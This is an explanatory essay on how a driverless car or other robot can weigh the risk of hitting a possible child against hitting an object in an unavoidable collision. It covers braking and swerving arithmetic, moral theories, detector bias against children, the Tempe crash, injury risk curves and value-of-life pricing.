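# Child or Object: How an Autonomous Robot Should Weigh Harm to a Person When It Cannot Avoid a Collision

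## The choice between a child and an object

In an unavoidable collision, every action open to a machine ends in hitting something. In one version, a driverless car or other robot must hit either an object or something that is, or may be, a child. Nearly everyone would have the machine hit the object. It is much harder to build a machine that does so, and for acceptable reasons, when the facts are uncertain. A worked case with fixed numbers helps show why.

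### The running case

A driverless car is travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) when an upright shape a metre tall appears 12.8 m ahead. A row of dustbins stands beside the shape, and there is no free gap on either side. A metre is about the height of a small child. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, used a dummy of 1.0 m and 15 kg to represent children aged three to five. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, an analysis of crashes from 2016 to 2020, found that "dart-out" crashes, in which a pedestrian runs suddenly into the road, remain a particular hazard for the youngest children.

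The first option is to brake. The system needs 0.2 s to react, during which the car covers 14 × 0.2 = 2.8 m, leaving 10 m for braking. The brakes slow the car at 8 m/s². After braking from speed u over distance d at deceleration a, the car's speed v is given by v² = u² − 2ad. Here v² = 14² − 2 × 8 × 10 = 196 − 160 = 36, so the car hits the shape at 6 m/s (22 km/h), 1.2 s after the shape appeared. A full stop would have taken about 15 m, including the distance covered during the reaction time.

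Now suppose the car steers without braking. It has to move 1.5 m sideways to get past the shape. If the tyres can also accelerate it sideways at 8 m/s², then 1.5 = ½ × 8 × t², so the move takes t = √(2 × 1.5 / 8), or about 0.61 s. Adding the reaction time makes 0.81 s, in which the car covers about 11.4 m at 14 m/s. It therefore misses the shape with 1.4 m to spare, then hits the dustbins at close to its original speed.

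The survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) credits Shiller and Sundar with the idea of a "last point" for steering, the shortest distance at which a car at a given speed can still steer round an obstacle. In the running case, the last point is 11.4 m, the car needs 15 m to stop, and the shape appears between the two. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed and steering distance only in proportion to it, so on these figures steering needs less room than stopping only above roughly 9.8 m/s (35 km/h). De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, found the same pattern with a more realistic model of a car. At higher speeds, a car that can swerve as well as brake can safely follow the vehicle ahead more closely than one that can only brake.

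The arithmetic above makes the swerve look easier than it is, because it treats the car as a point that can slide sideways at full acceleration as soon as its reaction time is over. De Iaco and colleagues object that such point-mass models produce manoeuvres no real car could carry out. A real car has to turn before it moves across, and while it is turned it takes up a wider strip of road. There is some margin, since the swerve still succeeds at any sideways acceleration above about 5.9 m/s², but a wet road could remove it.

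Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes much further and argues that, given how tyres grip and how little the car will know, braking in a straight line is always the least risky option. "Always" seems too strong, because steering sometimes works better. In 2011, *Active pedestrian safety by automatic braking and evasive steering* described a test car that chose between braking and steering round a pedestrian at speeds of up to 50 km/h, and Tolksdorf (2026) found in real-world tests that evasive steering can avoid some collisions that emergency braking cannot. But both systems steer to avoid hitting anything. Davnall's warning is more persuasive when the swerve is bound to end in a collision with something else, such as a row of dustbins. The running case assumes that the swerve works as calculated.

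Three more figures complete it, all of them illustrative:

- The impact at 6 m/s has a 2% chance of killing a child.
- Where a calculation needs every harm on one scale, a death counts as 10 million euros.
- Hitting the dustbins does 2,000 euros of damage and, in the plain version of the case, hurts nobody, including the car's occupants (the people riding in it).

The two sums of money are round numbers for easy arithmetic, but the 2% risk of death has some support. *Effect of reducing the posted speed limit to 30 km per hour*, a study of speed limits in Toronto, cites a meta-analysis that puts a pedestrian's risk of death at 5% for an impact at 30 km/h. It also cites a 90% survival rate at that speed, which would make the risk 10%. Those figures cover pedestrians in general and a faster impact, so 2% is only a plausible estimate for a child hit at 22 km/h.

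### Robots other than cars

Much slower machines can face a similar choice. Paez-Granados and Billard note that delivery robots, cleaning robots in malls and airports, and robots that support patients in hospitals already share space with pedestrians. Earlier crash tests of robots had mostly involved industrial arms and injuries to adult workers, so Paez-Granados and Billard drove a 60 kg wheeled robot into a child dummy. At 3.1 m/s, a blow to the chest carried a 32% probability of serious injury. At 1.5 m/s and below, they found no significant risk of serious injury from such a blow. But in 7 of 14 trials with the child dummy, the head's impact on the ground in the fall afterwards would probably have caused a serious injury. The percentages are rough because they had only one child dummy and injury data for young children are limited.

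A slow robot can nearly always stop in time. At 1.5 m/s, with the same 0.2 s reaction time and gentle braking at 2 m/s², it stops in less than 0.9 m. It cannot avoid a collision only when a child steps out very close to it.

A drone that loses power will come down somewhere, and its software may have a second or two to choose a parked car over a playground. A household robot may face a similar choice if it loses its balance between a toddler and a glass cabinet.

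### Why the plain case is not a dilemma

People would call the car's situation a dilemma even if its sensors left no doubt that the shape was a child, but philosophers use the word more narrowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent faces a moral dilemma when morality requires each of two actions and the agent can do either but not both. The dilemma is genuine only if neither requirement overrides the other. The entry uses an example from Plato to show a conflict that fails this test. Someone has borrowed a weapon from a friend, and the friend, now out of his mind, asks for it back. The borrower ought to return the weapon and also ought to protect people from harm, but the second duty so plainly outweighs the first that most people see no real dilemma.

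The choice between the child and the dustbins is a conflict of the same kind. The requirement not to run into a child overrides the requirement not to smash other people's property. In this case it is certain what the shape is, but not whether the impact would kill. Even so, a 2% chance of killing a child, with a higher chance of injury, far outweighs the damage to some dustbins. The weaker requirement still matters, so somebody owes the owner of the dustbins 2,000 euros in compensation. Another encyclopedia article, also called *Moral Dilemmas*, warns against confusing overriding a requirement with cancelling it, since an overridden requirement can still justify an apology or compensation.

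The case would be different with a child on each side, because the same duty would apply to both children and a duty cannot override itself. The standard example of such a conflict is William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. Some philosophers deny that even Sophie faces a genuine dilemma, because they think morality can require only that she save one child or the other.

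The case of the child and the object becomes hard when one of three things changes.

**The object is very costly.** If the robot would hit a museum piece in transit instead of the dustbins, the risk to the child is still 2%, but the property loss is at least a thousand times larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, casts doubt on the idea that one kind of duty always outweighs another, however slight the harm on one side and however much is at stake on the other. Many people will say that no price is high enough to justify the risk to the child, but anyone who wants a fixed ranking of children over property has to say how small a risk it covers.

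**The shape may not be a child.** It could be a bollard or an upright parcel. If there is an even chance that it is a child, almost nobody would hesitate to hit the dustbins instead. If the chance is one in a million, swerving at full speed into anything looks foolish. The right action changes at some probability in between, and the car's designers have to specify where. This need not be a genuine dilemma either, since one duty may prevail even if we don't know which. It is still a practical problem, because the car must act before it can find out.

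**Hitting the object endangers someone else.** If a concrete wall replaces the dustbins, swerving into it at 14 m/s endangers the car's occupants. If the car hits scaffolding, it endangers anyone standing on it. In the much-discussed tunnel problem, the car can spare a child only by hitting the tunnel wall and killing its occupant. The choice in these cases is between people, which makes them much closer to the cases on which moral philosophers disagree.

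### Theories that bear on the choice

In classic utilitarianism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* sets it out, an act is right if and only if the total good for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other available act, and a benefit to one person matters as much as a similar benefit to anyone else. Classic utilitarians meant the consequences that actually follow. A car must act before those are known, so in the engineering version it chooses the action with the lowest *expected harm*, which is the probability of each harm multiplied by its severity, added up over all the harms the action may cause. The price of the object and the probability that the shape is a child therefore both count, and in principle a large enough loss of property can outweigh a small enough risk to a child.

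Deontology judges choices by whether they conform to moral norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that in the most familiar forms of deontology, some choices are wrong however good their effects. That fits the conviction that nobody may run down a child to save a museum piece, but it gives less help when it is uncertain whether a shape is a child. Many deontologists distinguish between intending a death, causing one and merely risking one, and some hold that good enough consequences can justify a risk even where they could never justify an intentional killing. A ban on killing children therefore does not settle how a car should treat a one-in-a-thousand chance that the shape is a child.

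The trolley problem grew out of a disagreement between these two ways of thinking. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. Beside him she set a judge who can save five hostages from a mob by having an innocent man executed. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one and are appalled at the judge, though each would trade one life for five. Foot's explanation was that duties not to injure are stricter than duties to help. The judge would have to injure someone in order to help others, whereas the driver will injure someone whatever he does and so should do "the least injury he can". (She first made the driver a pilot, deciding whether to steer a crashing plane towards a less inhabited area, which is more or less the position of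 the failing drone.)

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, replaced the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but kills nobody. Thomson thought the bystander may still throw the switch, which is hard to reconcile with Foot's explanation. She eventually changed her mind, as Lillehammer recounts in a later essay collection also titled *The Trolley Problem*. A driverless car is more like the driver than the bystander. Thomson argued that a driver who does nothing still drives the trolley into the five and kills them. By the same reasoning, a car that stays in its lane and hits the child has not merely let something happen. The comparison is looser in other respects, because the trolley problem is about trading lives for lives, usually with outcomes fixed in advance. Foot herself remarked that in real life it would hardly ever be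 certain that the man on the track would die.

The First Law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround* forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. These laws favour the child over both the dustbins and the museum piece, because they do not mention property. They handle the other two variants badly. If a swerve spares the child but injures an occupant, the First Law forbids both courses. The law also does not account for probability. Read strictly, it would forbid every journey, because each carries some risk to somebody, but a looser reading might allow the car to ignore a 2% chance of death. The laws also assume that the robot can recognise a human being, but a car may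 not be able to tell whether a metre-tall shape 12.8 m ahead is one.

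## Telling a child from an object and estimating the injury

Before a car can choose between hitting an unidentified shape and hitting some dustbins, its software has to estimate what each of them is and how badly a collision would hurt anyone there. Both estimates are based on records of past cases, which include far fewer small children than adults.

### From sensor readings to a probability

Driverless cars usually combine cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras record shape and colour. Lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points at accurately measured distances, and radar does much the same with radio waves. A program called a detector finds objects in the readings, draws a box around each one and scores how well it fits labels such as "adult", "child" or "traffic cone".

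In some detectors, a higher score for "child" means lower scores for the other labels. In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) instead trained detectors to score each label separately and at several levels of generality, so one shape can score high as a pedestrian and low as a child. Either kind of score must be calibrated before it can be used as a probability. If the scores are calibrated, about 30% of the shapes that score 0.3 for "child" are children. Engineers can check this against labelled recordings, but the result holds only for streets that resemble the recordings.

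Lidar locates a shape accurately but often gives little clue to what it is, because a small child reflects only a few pulses. Cameras recognise objects better but measure distance less accurately. A metre-tall child 12.8 m away looks as tall in the image as a 1.7 m adult almost 22 m away, and Ma and colleagues suspect that this is why detectors distinguish children from adults so poorly. With a camera alone, the confusion could be dangerous. The car in the running case needs 15 m to stop, so if it mistook the child for the adult, it would seem to have enough room.

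Tracking software then links detections of the same shape over time. The track gives the shape's speed and heading, and several detections are better evidence than one. Finally, the software uses the track and the label to predict where the shape will go. A van will probably stay in its traffic lane, but a child may move unpredictably.

In the running case, the car has hardly any time for any of this. It must turn the wheel within about 0.3 s of the shape's appearance, which covers its 0.2 s reaction time and leaves 0.1 s to spare. A camera that takes ten images a second captures about three in that time.

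### How often detectors miss children

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest comparison of how well detectors find adults and children. The researchers ran eight widely studied detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets, in which they had labelled 19,524 pedestrians as adults and 591 as children. A pedestrian counted as missed unless the detector's box overlapped the true one by more than half.

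| | Adults missed | Children missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight detectors | 23.75% | 43.89% |
| Faster RCNN, one of the two best | 5.24% | 26.06% |
| Average by day | 18.80% | 41.25% |
| Average by night | 37.72% | 63.20% |

The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. It was proportionally much wider for the better detectors. Faster RCNN, for example, missed one adult in 19 but one child in four. Four years earlier, the audit *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had found that leading algorithms did clearly worse on children.

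These rates don't translate directly into danger on the road. Li and colleagues tested single images, and a car normally gets many. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that standard miss rates also give too much weight to people in distant crowds, when the pedestrian right in front of the car matters most. On the other hand, Li and colleagues labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing in front of them, and a child stepping out from behind a van would be harder to detect.

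Children are harder to detect partly because they are small. Li and colleagues found that the pedestrians missed by all the detectors tended, like the children, to have small bounding boxes. Children are also rare in the data. Li and colleagues' images contained 33 adults for every child, so a model trained on such images sees few examples of a child's proportions. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), on a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, adds that the usual training sets carry no age labels and that parked vehicles, poles and other people often hide part of a child. Posture may also matter. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that eight detectors were biased against pedestrians seen from the side, which is how a car's sensors view anyone crossing its path. A child who runs out also has no tracking history when the car must react.

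If a detector often misses children, its failure to detect one is weak evidence that no child is there. Suppose the chance of a child is 50% before the detector runs, and it then reports no pedestrian. If it misses 44% of children and never labels a bollard as a person, the chance of a child falls only to 0.44 / (0.44 + 1), or about 31%. With Faster RCNN it falls to about 21%. Using three images helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because whatever hides a child in the first image usually hides the child in the next two as well. With independent errors, the chance of missing a child in all three would be 0.44³, or about 8.5%.

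Missing a child altogether is different from mistaking a child for an adult. In results updated in 2026, Ma and colleagues tested detectors on nuScenes, a large public collection of driving recordings. The standard nuScenes test groups children with adults under "pedestrian", so a detector can do well on it while hardly ever recognising a child as a child. Ma and colleagues scored each label separately by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects of one kind with fewer false alarms. Their best combination of camera and lidar scored 89.2 for adults and 32.1 for children. Three earlier detectors had scored between 3.9 and 6.0 for children.

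A detector that scores 32 for children may still see far more than a third of them, because labelling a child as an adult also lowers the score. CenterPoint, which uses lidar alone, scored only 1.2 for nearby children but found 95.5% of pedestrians when any pedestrian label counted as correct, though a high figure is easier to reach for a detector that raises many false alarms, as lidar detectors often do. In the choice between the child and the dustbins, labelling the child an adult matters little, since nobody would want the car to hit an adult to save dustbins either. The wrong label does more harm when the software predicts how the person will move or how bad the injury will be.

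The newest systems may be closing part of the gap. *VLM-VPI* (2026) tested a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, on encounters with pedestrians under 18. The model produced 3 false negatives in 40 cases, compared with 10 in 40 for a controller with fixed rules, though some of that difference could be chance with so few cases. The system can also start its emergency response earlier and sustain it longer when it recognises a child, which cut near misses from 10 to 4. This is a precaution about behaviour and doesn't settle whether a person's age should count morally.

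### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

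The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected her, 5.6 s before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. The label changed to "other" at 5.2 s and back to "vehicle" at 4.2 s. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not tell that she was moving and predicted that she would stay where she was.

When a label lasted a little longer, the software did have a short track, but it used the track differently depending on the label. It predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane, and from 2.5 s before impact it predicted the same for a bicycle. It never labeled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. At 1.5 s, the label was back to "other", and the software planned a path around a stationary object. At 1.2 s, the label was "bicycle"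 again and the predicted position lay fully in the car's path for the first time, but it was too late to steer around her.

Two features of the emergency design made things worse. The software waited one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid braking hard for false alarms. And if the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to slow the car gently and sound an alarm, rather than brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

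The pedestrian was roughly 110 m away when the sensors first detected her. Even within the software's own limits on braking, the car could have stopped in about 40 m. The sensors had therefore detected her early enough, but the software mishandled their readings. But the NTSB gave the probable cause as the inattention of the human operator, who had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

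### What has changed since

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It also removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when a collision was certain. In Uber's simulation, the revised software recognised the woman from 88 m away and avoided the crash. This result is encouraging but limited, because Uber was testing its own software on a crash it already knew about.

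One newer approach doesn't use labels. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes an emergency monitor that retains any lidar reflection from the strip of road the car's body is about to pass through. The simulated tests used a stationary cylinder 0.6 m tall and speeds of up to about 30 km/h, well below the 50 km/h of the running case. Such a monitor can make a car brake for a child the detector has missed, but it can't help the car choose between the shape and the dustbins, because it doesn't distinguish between types of obstacle.

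Other developers train a single model to turn camera images into a path. Such a model does not have to produce an explicit probability that a shape is a child, which makes it harder for a designer to set rules about children. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models on 200 simulated scenes in which an adult or a child emerges from behind a vehicle. At first the models planned collision-free paths in 26% and 39% of scenes. After five rounds of extra training on the kinds of scene they had failed, they did so in 58% and 77%. A real car with the better model passed safely in 4 trials out of 5, up from 1 before the extra training.

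Most of the improvement came from slowing down before reaching the parked vehicle, and the models still braked weakly once the pedestrian appeared. The collision-free rate could also be misleading. It rose to 94% when Luo and colleagues left out training scenes with no pedestrian, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. Their hardest scenes gave the car at least 1.1 s before it would reach the pedestrian at its planned speed, whereas the running case allows 0.9 s.

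### From impact speed to the risk of death

Injury researchers take crashes in which they know, or can reconstruct, the impact speed, and fit a curve to the outcomes. The usual choice is the logistic curve:

p(v) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bv))

Here p is the probability of death or serious injury, v is the impact speed, and the data determine a and b. The curve is S-shaped. It stays near zero at low speeds, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near one. The curve is easier to use in terms of odds, p / (1 − p), because each extra km/h multiplies the odds by the same factor, e^b.

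In *The relationship between impact speed and the probability of pedestrian fatality*, Hussain, Feng and colleagues (2019) combined 20 studies and found that each extra km/h multiplies the odds of death by 1.11, with a 5% risk of death at 30 km/h. A 5% risk is odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. The running case's speed of 21.6 km/h is 8.4 km/h lower, so we divide those odds by 1.11^8.4, or about 2.4. The result is odds of 0.022, or a risk of 2.1%, which is close to the running case's 2%.

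More recent data give a much lower figure. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes, most of them from 2015 to 2022. At 21.6 km/h, their formula gives a risk of death of about 0.3% for a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height. One likely reason for the gap is that databases tend to contain too many severe crashes, which makes every speed look deadlier than it is. Monfort and Mueller corrected for this, but only five of the 20 studies in the meta-analysis did. Investigators also estimate impact speeds after the crash, and *Influence of impact speed estimation errors* found that random errors in those estimates flatten the risk curve, which would tend to raise the estimated risk at low speeds.

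But Monfort and Mueller left out everyone under 16. For children, Haus and Gabler (2019), in *Development of an Injury Risk Curve for Child Pedestrians in the U.S.*, fitted a logistic curve that uses height as well as speed. For a metre-tall child hit at 21.6 km/h it gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(−3.382 + 0.1069 × 21.6 − 0.007984 × 100)) ≈ 13%

for death or serious injury, compared with about 10% for a child of 1.38 m. The data are thin: 93 children, hit by vehicles of the 1990s. Of the 23 who died or were seriously hurt, 5 died. If the same share held at 21.6 km/h, the risk of death would be about 3%, though the true share is probably lower at such a modest speed. The 2% therefore lies inside a range from roughly 0.3% to 3%, and nearer the top of it.

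The estimates for serious injury agree more closely. An adult's risk reaches 10% at 24 km/h according to Monfort and Mueller, 25 km/h according to Autoliv, a maker of car safety equipment, and 16 mph (26 km/h) according to the AAA Foundation, which used data from 1990s crashes. Serious injury is therefore several times more likely than death in the running example, and a calculation that counts only deaths will understate the harm to the child.

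All these figures depend on a forecast of the impact speed, and a small change in braking or reaction time can nearly double the risk of death. If the brakes manage 7 m/s² instead of 8, the car hits the shape at 27 km/h and the meta-analysis curve gives a 3.7% risk. If instead the software needs one more camera image before it acts, which takes 0.1 s, the impact speed is 27.5 km/h and the risk is 3.9%.

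### A child's body and the front of a car

In Monfort and Mueller's sample, the front edge of the bonnet was 75 cm high on the median car and 109 cm high on the median pickup truck. The car's edge would strike a tall adult around the thigh and a metre-tall child in the chest. The pickup's edge is above the child's head.

Robinson, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Do sports utility vehicles (SUVs) and light truck vehicles (LTVs) cause more severe injuries...*, pooled 24 studies of pedestrians and cyclists. Being hit by one of these taller vehicles rather than an ordinary car raised the odds of death by 82% for children and by 44% in samples of adults or all ages. They also cite an American study in which each extra 10 cm of front-end height raised the odds of death by 81% for children and 21% for adults. A planner that uses one injury curve for every vehicle will therefore misestimate injuries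 for many of them.

A high front also tends to throw a person forward into the road, where the vehicle may run them over, while an adult hit by a low car might roll onto the bonnet. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared*, based on French national data, found that pedestrians were run over in half of collisions with trucks, and that this made death more likely. Even at full braking, the car in the running case travels another 2.3 m after the impact before it stops, far enough to run over a child who falls straight down.

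A person's body mass makes little difference when a car hits them, but a light robot is far harder on a child than on an adult at the same speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 15 kg child at 6 m/s and the two move off together, the child's speed jumps to 5.9 m/s, compared with 5.7 m/s for a 75 kg adult. The same rough calculation for a 60 kg delivery robot at 3.1 m/s gives 2.5 m/s for the child and 1.4 m/s for the adult.

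In *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, however, pedestrians under ten were about half as likely to die as those aged 20 to 29. This counts against multiplying the adult risk by a large factor for every child. It is no reason to think that a child survives a given impact better than an adult, because the comparison covers crashes as they happened, and young children may well be hit on slower streets.

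### Objects that may hold a person

A planner could kill someone if it classes prams, shopping trolleys and parked cars as objects that are harmless to hit. The standard nuScenes test leaves out strollers. Ma and colleagues report that the best detector scored 45.4 for strollers, while three earlier ones scored 0.9, 1.1 and 30.9. The best score was 57.2 for a category that combines dustbins, shopping trolleys and luggage. So a car may well detect an object without being able to tell whether it is a dustbin or a trolley with a toddler in the seat. Even a correct label would not show whether a pram or a parked car is empty.

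The swerve makes this worse, because the car hits the object at close to 50 km/h. On the meta-analysis curve, a pedestrian hit at that speed has about a 30% risk of death, about 15 times the risk from braking into the shape. Nobody has fitted that curve to babies in prams, but as a rough guide, swerving is more likely to kill a child than braking is if the chance that the "object" holds a child is above about 7%, even if the shape is certainly a child. The risk would be lower for the occupant of a parked car, since the bodywork absorbs much of the blow.

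The table gathers the quantities that a planner needs in the running case.

| Quantity | Value in the running case | How uncertain it is |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the shape | 12.8 m | Slightly, with lidar; more with a camera alone |
| Chance that the shape is a child | Varies | Very: even the best detectors that Li and colleagues tested missed about 26% of children |
| Where the shape will move | Assumed to stay put | Very, because it has only just appeared and has no track |
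| Impact speed after braking | 22 km/h | Moderately: about 27 km/h with slightly weaker brakes or a 0.1 s delay |
| Risk of death at 22 km/h | 2% | By a factor of about ten: roughly 0.3% to 3% |
| Risk of serious injury or death at 22 km/h | Not fixed | Moderately: about 8% from the adult curve of Monfort and Mueller, 13% from the child curve of Haus and Gabler |
| Whether the object holds a person | Assumed not | Slightly for a dustbin the car has recognised; very for a pram or a parked car |
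| Damage to the object | 2,000 euros | Slightly for dustbins; very if the car cannot tell what the object is |

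## Weighing by utility

Once a planner has a probability and a severity for each injury, the simplest way to compare two paths is to add up the harm on each. Scientific American's *Robot Be Good* recounts that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill thought ethical decisions were a matter of "moral arithmetic". Most ethicists doubt that such sums capture everything that matters, particularly justice, but a machine can compute them.

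### The sum

For each action a, the planner calculates the expected harm:

H(a) = Σ p × s × V

Here p is the probability of each harm, s is its severity on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (death or total destruction), and V is the value of the person or thing in a common unit, such as euros. The planner takes the action with the lowest H.

Suppose the shape in the running case is certainly a child and, for the moment, that death is the only harm to the child that counts.

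| Action | Harm | p | s | V (euros) | p × s × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake straight ahead | The child dies | 0.02 | 1 | 10,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Swerve | The dustbins are wrecked | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

So the car swerves. The totals differ by a factor of 100, so the estimates could be quite wrong without changing the decision. If the risk of death were 0.3% instead of 2%, braking would still score 30,000, fifteen times the score for the dustbins.

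The sum has to cover everyone, but Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that recent planners minimise only the car's own risk. They simulated 683 traffic scenes, such as junctions and merges, with a car that minimised its own risk, other road users' risk or the average of the two. Compared with minimising only the car's own risk, minimising the average cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's by 7.5% to 8.7%. In the running case, a planner that counted only damage to the car would probably hit the child, because hitting a 15 kg child at 6 m/s does less damage to a car than hitting a row of dustbins at 14 m/s.

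### The price at which the answer changes

Swerving has the lower total only if the damage to the object is below 0.02 × 10 million = 200,000 euros. Above that threshold, a planner that minimises the total brakes straight ahead and hits the child. The museum piece from the first section, at 2 million euros or more, is at least ten times that threshold.

The break-even point is proportional to the risk of death, so it is also uncertain. As the risk rises from 0.3% to 3%, the break-even point rises from 30,000 to 300,000 euros. At 30,000 euros, the car would hit a child to spare an expensive parked car, which hardly anyone would accept.

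The calculation is flawed partly because it ignores all nonfatal injuries. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, values these injuries as fractions of a death in its *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*. A minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death, a moderate one as 0.047, a serious one as 0.105, a severe one as 0.266 and a critical one as 0.593.

Using these fractions requires a probability for each grade of injury. Haus and Gabler's curve gives a metre-tall child a 13% risk of death or serious injury at this speed. Subtracting the 2% risk of death leaves 11% for serious injury. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) includes British crash records that offer a rough guide to the milder grades. Of the pedestrians hit at 20 to 30 km/h, 33% had severe injuries and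 67% had slight ones. The table below treats the slight injuries as minor and assumes that the British "severe" category also includes moderate injuries.

| Outcome for the child | Probability | Fraction of a death | Expected harm (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2% | 1 | 200,000 |
| Serious injury | 11% | 0.105 | 115,500 |
| Moderate injury | 20% | 0.047 | 94,000 |
| Minor injury | 67% | 0.003 | 20,100 |
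| Total | 100% | | 429,600 |

The break-even point more than doubles, to about 430,000 euros. It would be higher if some of the serious injuries were severe or critical, or if the total included medical bills, which FMCSA adds separately. But any plausible set of injury figures still gives a break-even point, and the museum piece still outweighs the child in this calculation.

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, avoid this result by leaving property out. Their planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the expected bodily harm, so a swerve that hurts nobody scores zero however much the object costs. This keeps harm to the child from being weighed against the object's price. The drawback is that when no path meets the planner's safety limits, it compares paths only by risk to people, so the slightest risk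 of a bruise outweighs the destruction of any object. This is close to a fixed ranking of people over property.

### Where the 10 million comes from

Economists call the figure the value of a statistical life. *Guidance on Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life* (Trottenberg and Rivkin, 2013) sets out the method that the US Department of Transportation still uses. It defines the value as the total amount people would pay for safety improvements that reduce the expected number of deaths by one. For example, if 10,000 people would each pay 1,000 dollars to cut their annual risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, so the value is 10 million dollars.

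Most of the evidence comes from wages. Employers have to pay more for dangerous work, and economists try to separate that premium from everything else that affects pay. Other studies examine what people spend on safety equipment for their cars, or ask them what they would pay to reduce a risk. Trottenberg and Rivkin identified 15 wage studies that used a complete US count of workplace deaths. They excluded six, including two whose estimates of about $22 million and $36 million they thought implausibly high. The other nine estimates ranged from $7.2 million to $12.8 million and averaged $9.1 million.

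Growth in prices and incomes has since raised the official figure to 14.2 million dollars for 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026). At that value, the death-only break-even point would be 284,000 dollars. The running case's 10 million euros is therefore the right order of magnitude, but only a rough figure.

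These studies measure how adults trade money against small risks to themselves. A four-year-old has no wage, and there is no obvious way to adapt the figure for children. The Department of Transportation uses one value for every age, though its analysts should tell decision-makers when a measure particularly affects infants. In 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission issued guidance that set the value for under-18s at twice the adult figure in some of its analyses. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 because it judged the evidence too thin (Federal Register, 2026). The report behind the doubling relied on four surveys about deaths from illness, whose respondents included parents in Milan and Orlando. The commission also objected that a person's value would halve on their 18th birthday. Doubling the value would move the death-only break-even point to 400,000 euros.

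Another method values years of life instead of lives. If a 40-year-old with 40 years left is valued at 10 million euros, each year is worth 250,000 euros. A four-year-old with 78 years left then counts for 19.5 million, and someone with eight years left counts for 2 million. Valuing older people's lives at less has been politically toxic in the United States since 2003, when the Environmental Protection Agency applied a "senior discount" to people over 65 and drew an outcry. When the alternative to hitting a child is hitting an object, counting life-years only raises the break-even point, but it would matter far more if the alternative were an old man.

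### Pricing a child or pricing a risk

Many people will object that a planner puts a price on a child when it compares the child with a museum piece in euros. The usual reply is that the figure applies to small changes in risk. The U.S. Coast Guard explains that a value of 13.2 million dollars means, for example, that people would pay about 132 dollars to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, not that any particular life is worth 13.2 million dollars.

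This is a good reply when a government is deciding how to spend a safety budget. Suppose it pays a million euros each time to spare a child a 2% risk of death. That comes to 50 million euros for each death prevented. If safer crossings prevent a death for every 10 million euros, the same money would prevent five deaths, so refusing to compare lives with money doesn't protect anyone. But a museum that keeps its million-euro exhibit will not normally spend the million on crossings.

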